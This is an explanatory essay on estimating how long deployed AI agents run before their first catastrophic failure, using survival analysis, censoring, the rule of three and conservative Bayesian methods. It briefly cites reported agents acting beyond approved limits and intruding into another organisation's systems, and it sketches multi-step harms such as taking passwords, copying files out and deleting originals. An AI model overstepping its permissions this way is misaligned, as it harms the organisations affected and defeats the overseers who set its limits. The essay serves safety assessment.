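# Estimating the time to first catastrophic failure of deployed learning agents

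## What is being estimated: failure, exposure, hazard and censoring

An AI agent is a system in which a model, usually a language model, chooses actions, such as editing files, running programs, sending messages or spending money, and carries them out through software tools. The time to first catastrophic failure is the amount of work such an agent does before it first causes harm so large, or so hard to reverse, that a single occurrence matters. Estimating it in advance is a problem in reliability engineering, the discipline that predicts how long products and systems will run before they fail. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the field's methods began with nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who needed to set profitable premiums. Engineers later applied them to aircraft, reactors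 and cars.

Interest in applying these methods to agents has grown as incidents have been reported. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) describes several disclosures between May and September 2026 by developers of leading models, whose agents had acted beyond their approved limits and in one case intruded into another organisation's production systems.

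A hypothetical agent has passed 100,000 test tasks without a catastrophe, and its developer plans to deploy it at one million tasks a day. The deployed agent will do as much work as the whole test in 2.4 hours. Passing the test reveals little about how long the agent will run before its first catastrophe. An agent that causes one catastrophe per ten million tasks would pass such a test 99 times in 100, then run for ten days on average before its first catastrophe. An agent that causes one per ten billion would almost always pass too, but would run for about 27 years on average.

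### Failure, conditions, evidence and exposure

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a specified operational envelope and documented evidence. They draw these three requirements as a "reliability triangle".

The same run can give different times to first failure, depending on what counts as catastrophic. Suppose the agent deletes a customer's database and engineers restore it from a backup within the hour. This is the first catastrophe if any unauthorised deletion counts, but not if only permanent losses do. NIST leaves this choice to the engineer and the customer, but they do have to make it. Pan and colleagues add that the definition should cover the agent's conduct as well as its output, so an agent that returns the right answer after using credentials without permission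 has failed.

The operational envelope is the set of operating conditions to which the claim applies: users, inputs, tools, permissions and expected attacks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that when people speak loosely of an ordinary program's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to carry a prediction from one environment to another. If the 100,000 test tasks ran in a sandbox with no access to payments, they are weak evidence about an agent that can pay invoices.

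A failure rate also needs a denominator, called exposure, which measures opportunities to fail. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, point out that calendar time is often the wrong measure for AI, and suggest use cycles, calls to the algorithm or, for a car, miles.

The choice of unit can change which of two agents looks safer. Suppose agent A causes one catastrophe per million tasks, and each task takes five minutes and ten tool calls. Agent B causes two per million tasks, but each of its tasks takes an hour and a hundred tool calls. A is twice as safe per task, but B is six times as safe per hour of work and five times as safe per tool call. The right unit depends on where the danger arises. Littlewood and Strigini note that safety-related failures of flight-control systems are most likely at take-off and landing,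 so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. For agents, Bouke counts attempts within a retry budget, since an agent that keeps trying after a block gets another chance to overstep with each attempt.

Real data show the same effect. Pan and colleagues reanalysed disengagements, the moments when a self-driving car leaves autonomous mode, from tests on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most disengagements of four companies, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per thousand miles. Zoox had 58, at a rate about seven times Waymo's. A disengagement is also much milder than a crash, and Pan and colleagues warn against pooling the two. Most incident reports about agents don't include exposure, so we can use them to learn what can go wrong but not to estimate how often it does.

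### Survival and hazard

Write T for the exposure an agent accumulates before its first failure. Nobody knows T beforehand, so the theory treats it as a random quantity. The survival function

S(t) = P(T > t)

is the probability that no failure has occurred by exposure t. It starts at 1 and never rises. Its complement, F(t) = 1 − S(t), is the probability of a failure by t.

The hazard h(t) is the rate of failure at exposure t among agents that have survived until then. It equals f(t)/S(t), where f(t) is the probability density of T. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, which gives the speed at one instant and may differ at the next. When exposure is counted in whole tasks, the hazard at the 500th task is the probability that an agent fails on it after surviving the first 499.

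Adding up the hazard from 0 to t gives the cumulative hazard H(t). Because f(t) is the rate at which S(t) falls, h(t) is minus the slope of the logarithm of S(t). It follows that H(t) = −ln S(t), or

S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial for cancer researchers, interpret the cumulative hazard H(t) as the number of events expected by time t if the event could repeat. The probability of failure by time t is just under 1% when H(t) is 0.01, 63% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3.

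The simplest model has a constant hazard λ. Then H(t) = λt and S(t) = exp(−λt), so the time to failure is exponentially distributed with mean 1/λ. After a million tasks without failure, the agent's chance of failing on the next one is the same as it was on the first. The clean record may change what an observer believes about λ without changing λ itself.

The Weibull distribution adds a shape parameter κ to a scale parameter α:

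S(t) = exp(−(t/α)^κ),  h(t) = (κ/α)(t/α)^(κ−1).

When κ = 1, the distribution reduces to the exponential and the hazard is constant. The hazard falls with exposure when κ is below 1, as it does for patients recovering from surgery (an example from Clark and colleagues), and rises when κ is above 1, as it does for parts that wear out. NIST describes many products as following a "bathtub" curve, in which the failure rate starts high and falls as manufacturing defects are exposed, stays flat for a long period, then rises as the products wear out. An agent does not wear out physically, but its hazard could plausibly rise during a long deployment if it accumulates stale memory or broader permissions.

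How far we can extrapolate from a short record depends on how the hazard changes as an agent completes more tasks. Three individual agents could each have a 1% chance of catastrophe in the first 100,000 tasks but different chances over later tasks, if their hazards change differently.

| Shape κ | Hazard | Catastrophe by 100,000 tasks | By 1 million | By 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falling | 1% | 3% | 16% |
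| 1 | constant | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 1.5 | rising | 1% | 27% | nearly certain |

Counting failures in a test of 100,000 tasks could not distinguish these agents, but their risks of failure differ greatly after a month at a million tasks a day. Fitted shape parameters also need careful interpretation. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) discusses Weibull fits with κ below 1 for current agents, and shows that frailty, meaning unobserved differences in failure rate (here between tasks), can produce such a fit even if the hazard never falls within any task.

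The mean time to failure does not show how likely an early failure is. NIST gives the example of a space probe whose computer has a constant failure rate and a mean life of 30 months. Its chance of surviving a two-year mission is exp(−24/30), or 0.45. Under a constant hazard, only 37% of units survive to the mean. When even the first failure matters, the useful figure is the exposure at which the chance of failure reaches some tolerable level p. For a constant hazard λ, this is −ln(1 − p)/λ. An agent with a constant hazard and a mean of ten million tasks to catastrophe reaches a 1% chance of one after about 100,000 tasks. At a million tasks a day, that takes about 2.4 hours, compared with a mean of ten days.

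The mean is even more misleading when units differ in how quickly they fail. If half of all customer installations fail after 1,000 tasks on average and the other half after 20 million, the overall mean is about 10 million tasks, yet half the installations fail before their 8,000th task. Clark and colleagues say that analysts of survival data seldom use the mean because the data are heavily skewed.

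### Censoring

Most tests end before every unit has failed. If an agent is still running at the end, the observer knows only that T is larger than the exposure so far. Statisticians call this right censoring. The running example is an extreme case because its only observation is T > 100,000.

Leaving the survivors out of the analysis makes an agent look worse than it is, because they tend to be the units that last longest. Suppose a company tests eight copies of an agent for up to 100,000 tasks each and counts any unauthorised deletion as a failure. Four fail, after 10,000, 30,000, 60,000 and 80,000 tasks. One copy stops after 20,000 tasks because a customer's trial licence runs out, an operator stops another after 50,000, and two reach the end. The four that failed lasted 45,000 tasks on average, but all eight together ran 450,000 tasks with four failures, or one failure per 112,500 tasks.

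That second figure comes from a likelihood that includes the censored units. Hong and colleagues give the general form, in which each failed unit contributes its density f(t) and each unfailed unit contributes its survival probability S(t). With a constant hazard λ, r failures and a total exposure of E, the likelihood is λ^r exp(−λE), which is largest at λ = r/E. With no failures, the estimated hazard is exactly zero, which is not credible.

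The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, assumes no particular shape for S. At each failure, it multiplies the current estimate of S by the fraction of agents still running just before the failure that survived it. A censored agent is included in the count of running agents until its observation ends.

| Thousand tasks | Event | Running just before | Multiply by | Estimated S |
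|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | failure | 8 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 20 | licence runs out | 7 | – | 0.875 |
| 30 | failure | 6 | 5/6 | 0.729 |
| 50 | operator stops the agent | 5 | – | 0.729 |
| 60 | failure | 4 | 3/4 | 0.547 |
| 80 | failure | 3 | 2/3 | 0.365 |
| 100 | trial ends | 2 | – | 0.365 |

The estimated chance of getting past 80,000 tasks is about 36%. Dropping the four survivors would make it zero, and treating all four as having lasted to the end would make it 50%. The estimate does not extend beyond 100,000 tasks, and the last part of it is based on only two or three agents. Researchers already apply the method to agents. For example, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) draws Kaplan–Meier curves for the step at which an agent first makes a certain claim, and treats runs that never make the claim as censored at step 20.

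NIST notes that the precision of an estimate depends far more on the number of failures than on the number of units tested, so a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail. Reliability is therefore harder to estimate for more reliable products, because fewer units fail during a test.

All of this assumes that censoring is unrelated to what would have happened to the agent next. A limit fixed in advance, such as the end of the trial at 100,000 tasks, meets that condition, but stopping an agent because its behaviour looks worrying violates it. The estimate of S at 80,000 tasks would be 0.29 if the copy stopped at 50,000 had been about to fail, and 0.44 if it would have lasted the whole trial. With only eight agents, one such stop can change the estimate this much, and the data cannot show which case is true.

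When operators stop runs because they see a failure coming, ignoring the reason for those stops systematically biases the estimated failure rate downward. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, 100 would fail without intervention. Operators notice and stop 80 of these, and the other 20 later fail. An analyst who treats the 80 as ordinary censored runs finds 20 failures among the remaining 920, or 2.2%, although the agent alone would have failed in 10% of runs. Recording the stops as a competing risk, meaning a separate way for a run to end, gives 20 failures in 1,000 runs, or 2%. This is the correct rate for the agent and its operators together. A company that plans to reduce supervision needs the 10% figure, which the competing-risk method cannot recover.

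Operators do behave like this. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on a study of Anthropic's coding agent in which experienced users let the agent work for longer without approving each step, yet interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. Refusals are rare, however. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users refuse mainly dangerous actions. If the refused 3% contain most of the dangerous actions, field records greatly understate the agent's hazard without human oversight, but if people refuse more or less at random, the records are close to right.

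The bias can also go in the other direction. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* (Piovani, Nikolopoulos and Bonovas, 2021) discusses hospital studies of COVID-19 in which the outcome was mechanical ventilation or death within 28 days. Censoring discharged patients on the day they went home assumes that they faced the same risk as patients still in hospital, and so overestimates the risk. The paper recommends keeping discharged patients in the analysis as event-free until day 28. An agent that completes its task and shuts down is like a discharged patient because it can no longer fail on that task.

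One partial correction is inverse probability of censoring weighting, which *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* recommends considering when patients drop out for reasons connected with their treatment. For agents, the analyst would use the logs to estimate each run's probability of staying under observation, then give more weight to runs that continued when operators stopped most similar runs. This works only to the extent that the logs record what the operators were reacting to.

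### From one agent to a fleet

A popular agent runs as many copies at once, and the public notices the first catastrophe by any of them. If each of N copies fails by exposure t with probability F, and the copies fail independently, then all survive with probability (1 − F)^N and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − F)^N.

NIST calls this the series model, after a series circuit, which fails when any one component fails. The fleet's hazard is the sum of the hazards of its copies. If F is one in a thousand for each copy, a fleet of a thousand copies has a 63% chance of at least one failure.

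Civil aviation has reasoned this way for decades. Littlewood and Strigini cite the requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. Over the 30-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, that rate still leaves a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems. This probability implies roughly 100 million flight hours, and the hypothetical agent would do that many tasks in 100 days. Its hazard would have to stay below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per task to hold its chance of a catastrophe to 0.1 over one year.

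Splitting work among copies carries the same risk as giving it all to one agent only if the hazard is constant. For the three agents in the table of shapes, suppose a million tasks are split among 1,000 fresh, independent copies instead of given to one agent. With a constant hazard, the chance of catastrophe stays at 10%. With a falling hazard (κ = 0.5), it rises from 3% to 63%, because every copy is in its dangerous early period. With a rising hazard (κ = 1.5), it drops from 27% to 1%. A report that an agent "ran a million tasks" therefore omits important information unless it also gives the number of copies and when each one started afresh.

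Independence is the less plausible assumption. Copies of an agent share a model, and often the same tools and instructions, so an input that makes one fail may make them all fail. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model showed a strong tendency to fail together, and conclude that one should not multiply their reliabilities together without support for independence. Bouke observes that a common model, a shared environment or common task difficulty can be enough to correlate copies that never communicate. Without independence, the chance of at least one failure can lie anywhere between F and the smaller of 1 and NF. The lower end applies when all copies fail together or not at all, and the upper end when no two ever fail together. For the thousand copies above, the range is 0.1% to 100%.

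When copies tend to fail together, the chance of seeing any failure is lower than if they failed independently, but more copies fail when it happens. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 copies runs a model that has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw. With the flaw, each copy has a 1% chance of failing, and without it none can fail. Each copy's overall chance of failing is one in a thousand. The fleet's chance of at least one failure is about 10%, compared with 63% if the copies failed independently. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, so if the flaw exists, about ten copies fail. If an event is catastrophic because many copies fail at once, the independent calculation may badly understate the risk, even though it overstates the chance of any failure.

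### Agents that change while under observation

The formulas so far describe a single system that stays fixed throughout its exposure, but a learning agent seldom does. Its developer retrains the model, the agent writes to its own memory between tasks, and someone adds a tool or widens a permission. Any of these can change the hazard partway through the record. Hong and colleagues add that performance can deteriorate after deployment even if the agent doesn't change, because field conditions have drifted from those in training.

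The relation S(t) = exp(−H(t)) still holds when the hazard jumps, and it shows that a good record can be a poor guide to future risk. Suppose an agent starts with a hazard of 10⁻⁹ per task and runs a million tasks a day for 30 days. H reaches 0.03, which gives a 3% chance of catastrophe. An update then raises the hazard to 10⁻⁷. H grows by 1 over the next ten days, so an agent that survived the first month has a 63% chance of catastrophe in that time. The first month's record would have contained no sign of this. Updates meant as repairs can also raise the hazard. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that there is no bound on how much a bad software fix could increase unreliability, and that the only way they could see to gain confidence in a fix was to run the program for a long time and see no failure arise from it.

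Pan and colleagues therefore regard evidence as valid only while the conditions behind it remain materially unchanged. They would treat every update an agent makes to itself as a repair that requires a version number and fresh tests. For the hypothetical agent, this means counting both exposure since deployment and exposure since the last change that could matter. Memory complicates the second count because copies that start out identical drift apart as they learn from different customers. After some weeks, a single F may no longer describe them all.

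## Testing and operation in which nothing has failed

Suppose the hypothetical agent does not change after its test, and the 100,000 tasks it completed without failure are a random sample of the work it will do for customers. Even under these generous assumptions, a record without failures sets only a loose limit on the failure rate, and any forecast from it depends heavily on what the forecaster believed before the test.

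### The rule of three

Let p be the agent's unknown probability of causing a catastrophe on any one task. If tasks are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention rejects any value of p that would have produced so clean a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound, which solves

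(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about −ln(0.05)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, this is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits its formal statement to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983.

For the running example, the bound is 3 in 100,000 per task. At a million tasks a day, the failure-free test is therefore compatible with up to 30 catastrophes a day. Showing that the rate is below one a year, or 1 in 365 million tasks, takes about 1.1 billion tasks without failure, which is three years of operation at full volume. The same factor of three applies to any period, so showing at 95% confidence that failures happen less than once a decade takes thirty years without one.

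The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above the bound would fail such a test at least 95 times in 100. It is not the probability that this agent's rate is below the bound, which also depends on how many bad agents were likely to reach the test.

For very short records, the exact bound is somewhat lower than 3/n. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which proposes rules for letting agents act without approval, calculates that after ten actions without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%. The rule of three would give 30%.

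One failure makes the test much longer. In *CORE-RL* (2026), it takes 45 simulated episodes without a failure to show, at 90% confidence, that a learned control policy has a failure rate below 5%. With one failure it takes 77 episodes, and with three it takes 132. For the running example, one catastrophe during the test would raise the requirement from 1.1 billion tasks to about 1.7 billion.

Kaur uses the same arithmetic to defend safety benchmarks against the criticism that they are nearly worthless. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100 has only a 0.5% chance of completing a 520-prompt benchmark without giving one, so a clean result is strong evidence against harm that common. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000 passes 95% of the time, and catastrophes even rarer than that would matter at a million tasks a day.

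### What the count of clean tasks leaves out

Test tasks are rarely independent. Developers often write a few hundred templates and generate variants of each, and an agent that handles one variant safely will probably handle the others safely too. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If the 100,000 tasks came from 4,000 templates with 25 variants each, and ρ were 0.1, they would provide as much evidence as about 29,000 independent tasks. The bound would rise from 30 catastrophes a day to about 100. Kaur warns that the correction is only a first approximation when failures are rare.

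A mismatch between the test and real use is worse, because correcting the count can't fix it. Suppose the agent fails only on one kind of request, which makes up a millionth of the test and a tenth of real traffic. The test will almost certainly show no failures. As Kaur points out, finding no failures on one set of inputs puts no upper limit on the failure rate on another, unless something links the two. When Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison can't show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks.

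Human review also creates a mismatch. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* examines a scheme in which each rejected action resets the count of clean actions to zero, so the count includes only actions that a person approved. The record therefore reflects the agent and its overseer together, as do records of runs that operators stop early.

Some catastrophes require several steps, such as obtaining a password, copying files to an outside server and then deleting the originals. Evaluators often test each step separately, starting the agent from a prepared state. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what it proves if the agent never completes any step. The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. Let p be the chance of success at each of k steps, and let the agent make B attempts in all. If every failure returns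 it to the first step, it completes the whole chain with probability about Bp^k when p is small. If it keeps its progress, the probability is about (Bp)^k/k!, which grows much faster with B.

In one example, an agent fails all ten attempts at each of the four steps in a chain. This record supports the conclusion, at 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the chain stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts if setbacks erase all progress, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress. An agent with a lasting memory, or one that leaves files for its next run, is closer to the second case.

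The calculation also assumes that each step's success rate in deployment is no higher than the rate measured in the test, whatever has happened before that step. A limit on the average rate is not enough. Suppose that a hidden condition, such as a misconfigured server, makes every step succeed in 1% of deployments, and that no step succeeds in the rest. Each step then has an average success rate of 1%. Multiplying the averages gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that a chain of two steps succeeds, but the true chance is 1 in 100.

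### From a bound to a forecast

Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian inference to estimate the time to first failure, rather than only an upper bound on the failure rate. They start with a probability distribution for the unknown rate (the prior) and update it on the evidence to get a second distribution (the posterior).

Assume a constant hazard λ, and describe beliefs about it by a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) exp(−bλ). Its mean is a/b, so it behaves roughly like a memory of a failures in b units of exposure. The probability of no failure during a test of length t₀ is exp(−λt₀). Multiplying the two gives λ^(a−1) exp(−(b + t₀)λ), which is another gamma distribution with b + t₀ in place of b. Averaging the survival function exp(−λt) over this posterior gives the probability of a further stretch t without failure:

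((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a.

For an observer with no relevant knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini give every value of λ equal weight. This corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0, and the formula becomes

t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half, so after any period without failure, such an observer gives even odds of another period of the same length without one. For the hypothetical agent, the median time to first catastrophe is therefore another 100,000 tasks, or 2.4 hours of deployment. Its chance of getting through the first day without a catastrophe is 1 in 11, and through the first month, 1 in 301. The developer would need 19 years without a catastrophe before the chance of another such year reached 95%.

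Littlewood and Strigini concede that this prior is rather unrealistic, because engineers nearly always know something about what they have built. Better knowledge can improve the forecast enormously. But then the knowledge is doing most of the work, as a simple identity shows. For any prior whatever,

P(T > t₀ + t | T > t₀) = P(T > t₀ + t) / P(T > t₀).

The left side is the chance that the agent lasts a further t after passing the test. On the right, the numerator is the chance the observer gave, before the test, of the agent lasting through both the test and the further t, and the denominator is the chance they gave of it passing. Passing can therefore multiply the observer's confidence that the agent will last a given time by at most one over the chance they gave of it passing. For a developer who was 90% sure that the agent would pass, that confidence can rise by at most 11% in relative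 terms, whether the target is a day or a century.

Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which a program runs for 1,000 hours without failure and the requirement is a median life of a million hours. Under one prior that just meets this requirement after the test, the program had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test. They conclude that an observer must already believe in the program to believe in it afterwards. This is slightly too strong. Under a prior with a = 0.1003 and b = 1, the chance is only 25% before the test and still reaches 50% after it. But an observer with that prior gave the program only an even chance of passing, so the pass was substantial evidence. A short test can weed out agents that might well be terrible, but it adds very little confidence in an agent that everyone already expected to pass.

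### Life tests and redundant versions

This problem arose in aviation long before it arose with AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a flight system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean life of 10¹⁰ hours. They calculated how long engineers would wait, on average, to see one failure.

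| Units on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is too few to distinguish this system reliably from one ten times worse. Doing so with a small chance of error in either direction takes about three failures and 342 years, even with 10,000 units.

Testing time is less of an obstacle for an AI agent, because a developer can start 10,000 copies far more cheaply than a manufacturer can build 10,000 flight computers. The number of tasks is still an obstacle, since 1.1 billion tasks at a hypothetical ten cents each would cost $110 million. The tasks must also resemble real work, and someone or something has to judge correctly whether each one ended in catastrophe.

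Redundancy seems to avoid the need for the long test. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program and a vote masks any single error, so that the system fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If the versions fail independently, each with probability p = 10⁻⁶ per run, the system fails with probability of about 3p², or 3 × 10⁻¹², per run. At one run per second, the probability that it fails within an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Ordinary testing can establish p for each version, and the system's failure probability can then be calculated from it.

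Butler and Finelli show that, without the assumption that versions fail independently, the same test results allow any failure probability from zero to about 10⁻² for that hour. The only way to narrow the range is to measure how often versions fail together, and for a highly reliable system that requires the same impossibly long test as before. In one of their examples, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would estimate the system's failure probability at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is several hundred times too low.

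Experiments have contradicted the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams writing the versions have no contact. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, it suggests that the input is hard and that other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

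The same reasoning applies when a developer has a second model check each of an agent's actions. If the agent attempts one dangerous action per 100,000 tasks and the checker misses 1% of dangerous actions in a test, multiplying the two rates gives one catastrophe per ten million tasks. But if the requests that mislead the agent also mislead the checker, the true rate could be up to a hundred times higher. Pan and colleagues noted that agents built on the same model tend to fail together.

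Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the best-known calculation for road vehicles in 2016. They started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show at 95% confidence that they were at least as safe. Showing a 20% improvement, in a test that included some fatalities, would take about five billion miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reproduces these figures. At the time of that paper, Waymo had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads.

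### Conservative Bayesian inference

If a strong forecast has to come largely from the prior, the prior needs a good justification, and a full distribution is hard to justify. An engineer may have reasons to be 90% confident that a failure rate is below some target, but hardly any reason to prefer one shape for the distribution below that target over another. When the data contain few or no failures, this arbitrary choice can determine the forecast. Conservative Bayesian inference, which reliability researchers at City, University of London, and their colleagues have developed since 2011, avoids the choice.

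In Zhao and colleagues' version, the assessor starts by stating only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Infinitely many priors are consistent with this statement. The assessor then chooses a claim to evaluate, for example that the failure rate is below some bound p that is looser than ε. Among these priors, the method finds the one that gives the claim the least support after the test.

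When nothing has failed, the worst prior puts all its weight on two values. A share θ sits at ε, the highest rate that the assessor's statement allows for a good system. The remaining 1 − θ sits just above p, because a bad system that only just misses the claim is the hardest kind for a test to expose. After n clean trials, confidence in the claim is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

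Setting this equal to a required confidence c and solving for n gives approximately

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues applied this to vehicles whose makers aimed to be 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor with 90% prior confidence that they had succeeded needs 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor with 10% prior confidence needs 476 million, well above Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The two methods require about the same mileage when prior confidence is close to 50%.

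Suppose the claim for the hypothetical agent is fewer than one catastrophe a year, and the goal is one a century. With 90% prior confidence that the agent meets the goal, the required test falls from 1.1 billion clean tasks to about 275 million. The developer has run only 100,000, which raises confidence in the claim from 90% to 90.002%.

The worst prior depends on the question. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves for the probability of surviving the next m trials, which is closer to what a deployer wants to know. Under their result, with the same 90% belief and the same clean test, the agent has at least a 93% chance of getting through its first day and about a 90% chance of getting through its first month. For the first day, the worst case is a bad agent that causes a catastrophe about once in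 400,000 tasks. It would have a 78% chance of passing the test and then a 92% chance of failing on the first day.

Someone who reused the yearly claim's worst-case prior to estimate the chance of a first day without failure would get 99.97%. Zhao and colleagues warn against this because a prior that is conservative for one question can be too optimistic for another.

After the same 100,000 tasks without a failure, an observer with no prior knowledge would put the chance of a failure-free first day at 9%, while one who was already 90% confident that the system met its goal would put it at 93%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the prior belief, so the grounds for that belief matter more than the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ, the strength of the belief, on the share of earlier systems that passed similar checks and then met their goals in long use. They would lower this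 figure somewhat in case the history is unreliable. However long the test runs, their method does not let the assessor claim a failure rate below ε.

### Correlated tests and coarse records

All these calculations treat trials as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow the assessor to doubt that assumption. In their model, the system has an overall failure rate x, but after a failure it fails on the next trial with probability λ. If λ is larger than x, failures come in clusters separated by long runs without failure.

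In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ and wants to claim that it is below 10⁻⁴. If trials are independent, confidence in the claim rises with each failure-free trial and eventually approaches certainty. If the assessor even slightly suspects that trials are positively correlated, confidence rises for a while and then falls, and after enough failure-free trials it is lower than it was at the start.

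A long clean run has two competing explanations. One is a good system with a small failure rate ε, which produces n clean trials with probability (1 − ε)^n. This probability shrinks slowly as n grows. The other is a bad system whose failures cluster completely, so that it fails on every trial or on none. If its overall failure rate is 10⁻⁴, it produces a clean run of any length with probability 0.9999, so over a long enough run it becomes the better explanation. Salako and Zhao mention practical causes that would produce the same clean record, including test cases that are too easy and checking software that misses failures. A sandbox that never presents the agent with its one dangerous situation would also do this, and 100,000 tasks in it would amount to little more than one trial.

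Salako and Zhao discuss the counterintuitive result that a system with a few isolated failures on its record can deserve more confidence than one with none. Such failures show that the test was able to provoke and detect failure, and that failures don't all occur together. Developers can get some of the same reassurance by planting known faults and checking whether the test catches them.

The quality of the records also matters, though mainly after a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but many logs record only that it failed. Before any failure, the missing detail makes no difference to the number of trials required, but after one failure it makes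 a very large difference. In one case, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. If the log gives the type of failure, regaining 95% confidence takes about ten trillion further correct decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as an analysis without the type would suggest.

The more detailed log leads to the harsher verdict because an assessor may have believed that a good monitor almost never makes the recorded kind of error. One such error is then strong evidence that the monitor is not good. If the assessor's prior knowledge allows that a good monitor never makes one of the two kinds of error, no finite amount of error-free operation restores the lost confidence. An agent's log that records only "task failed" has the same weakness as the less detailed log, because it does not distinguish a needless refusal from an unauthorised deletion.

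### Could an agent be free of catastrophic faults?

A system may, however, have no catastrophic fault at all. If an assessor gives this possibility a probability q, the system's chance of surviving forever is at least q, and clean trials raise that chance by providing evidence against a fault. Allowing for this possibility also prevents the decline in confidence that correlation causes, because a fault-free system is certain to pass any number of trials. In Salako and Zhao's example of a reactor protection system, the assessor starts 70% confident that the system is fault-free, and further clean trials never reduce confidence in the claimed bound.

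Doubt about whether failures are independent still limits the assessor's confidence. If φ is the prior probability that failures are positively correlated, and the claimed failure rate is small, confidence can never exceed about q/(q + φ). With q at 70% and φ at 10%, the limit is 87.5%. To reach 95% with the same q, the assessor would have to put φ below 3.7%.

Justifying a value for q is harder. Salako and Zhao consider q for reactor protection software because such software can be simple enough to analyse completely. They say that driving software cannot be expected to be fault-free, since it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. The case is weaker still for a general-purpose agent, whose tasks are more varied. A language model that picks its words by sampling also gives every possible output a nonzero probability, unless the sampling procedure excludes the unlikely ones.

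An agent with a very low failure rate would serve the argument nearly as well as a fault-free one. At one catastrophe per trillion tasks, for example, it has only a 0.1% chance of failing in a billion tasks. But the developer needs a reason to believe the rate is that low, and the record of earlier models from the same process provides little. Littlewood and Strigini show that, starting from ignorance, after n successes in n products, the expected probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten models that achieved the required rate would therefore leave a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh does not. Even this figure assumes that the eleventh is like the others and that someone has confirmed the rates of the first ten, which would take trillions of tasks.

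A prior belief in fault-freeness is easier to defend for a small, conventional program that can block or override the model's actions. Zhao and colleagues make this argument for vehicles, where a simple backup system can bring the car to a safe stop whatever the learned driver does. For an agent, the program could be a payment gate that rejects any transfer above a fixed limit. Engineers can analyse such a gate fully, although Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof may contain errors, and that it applies to a formal description that may not match the real system.

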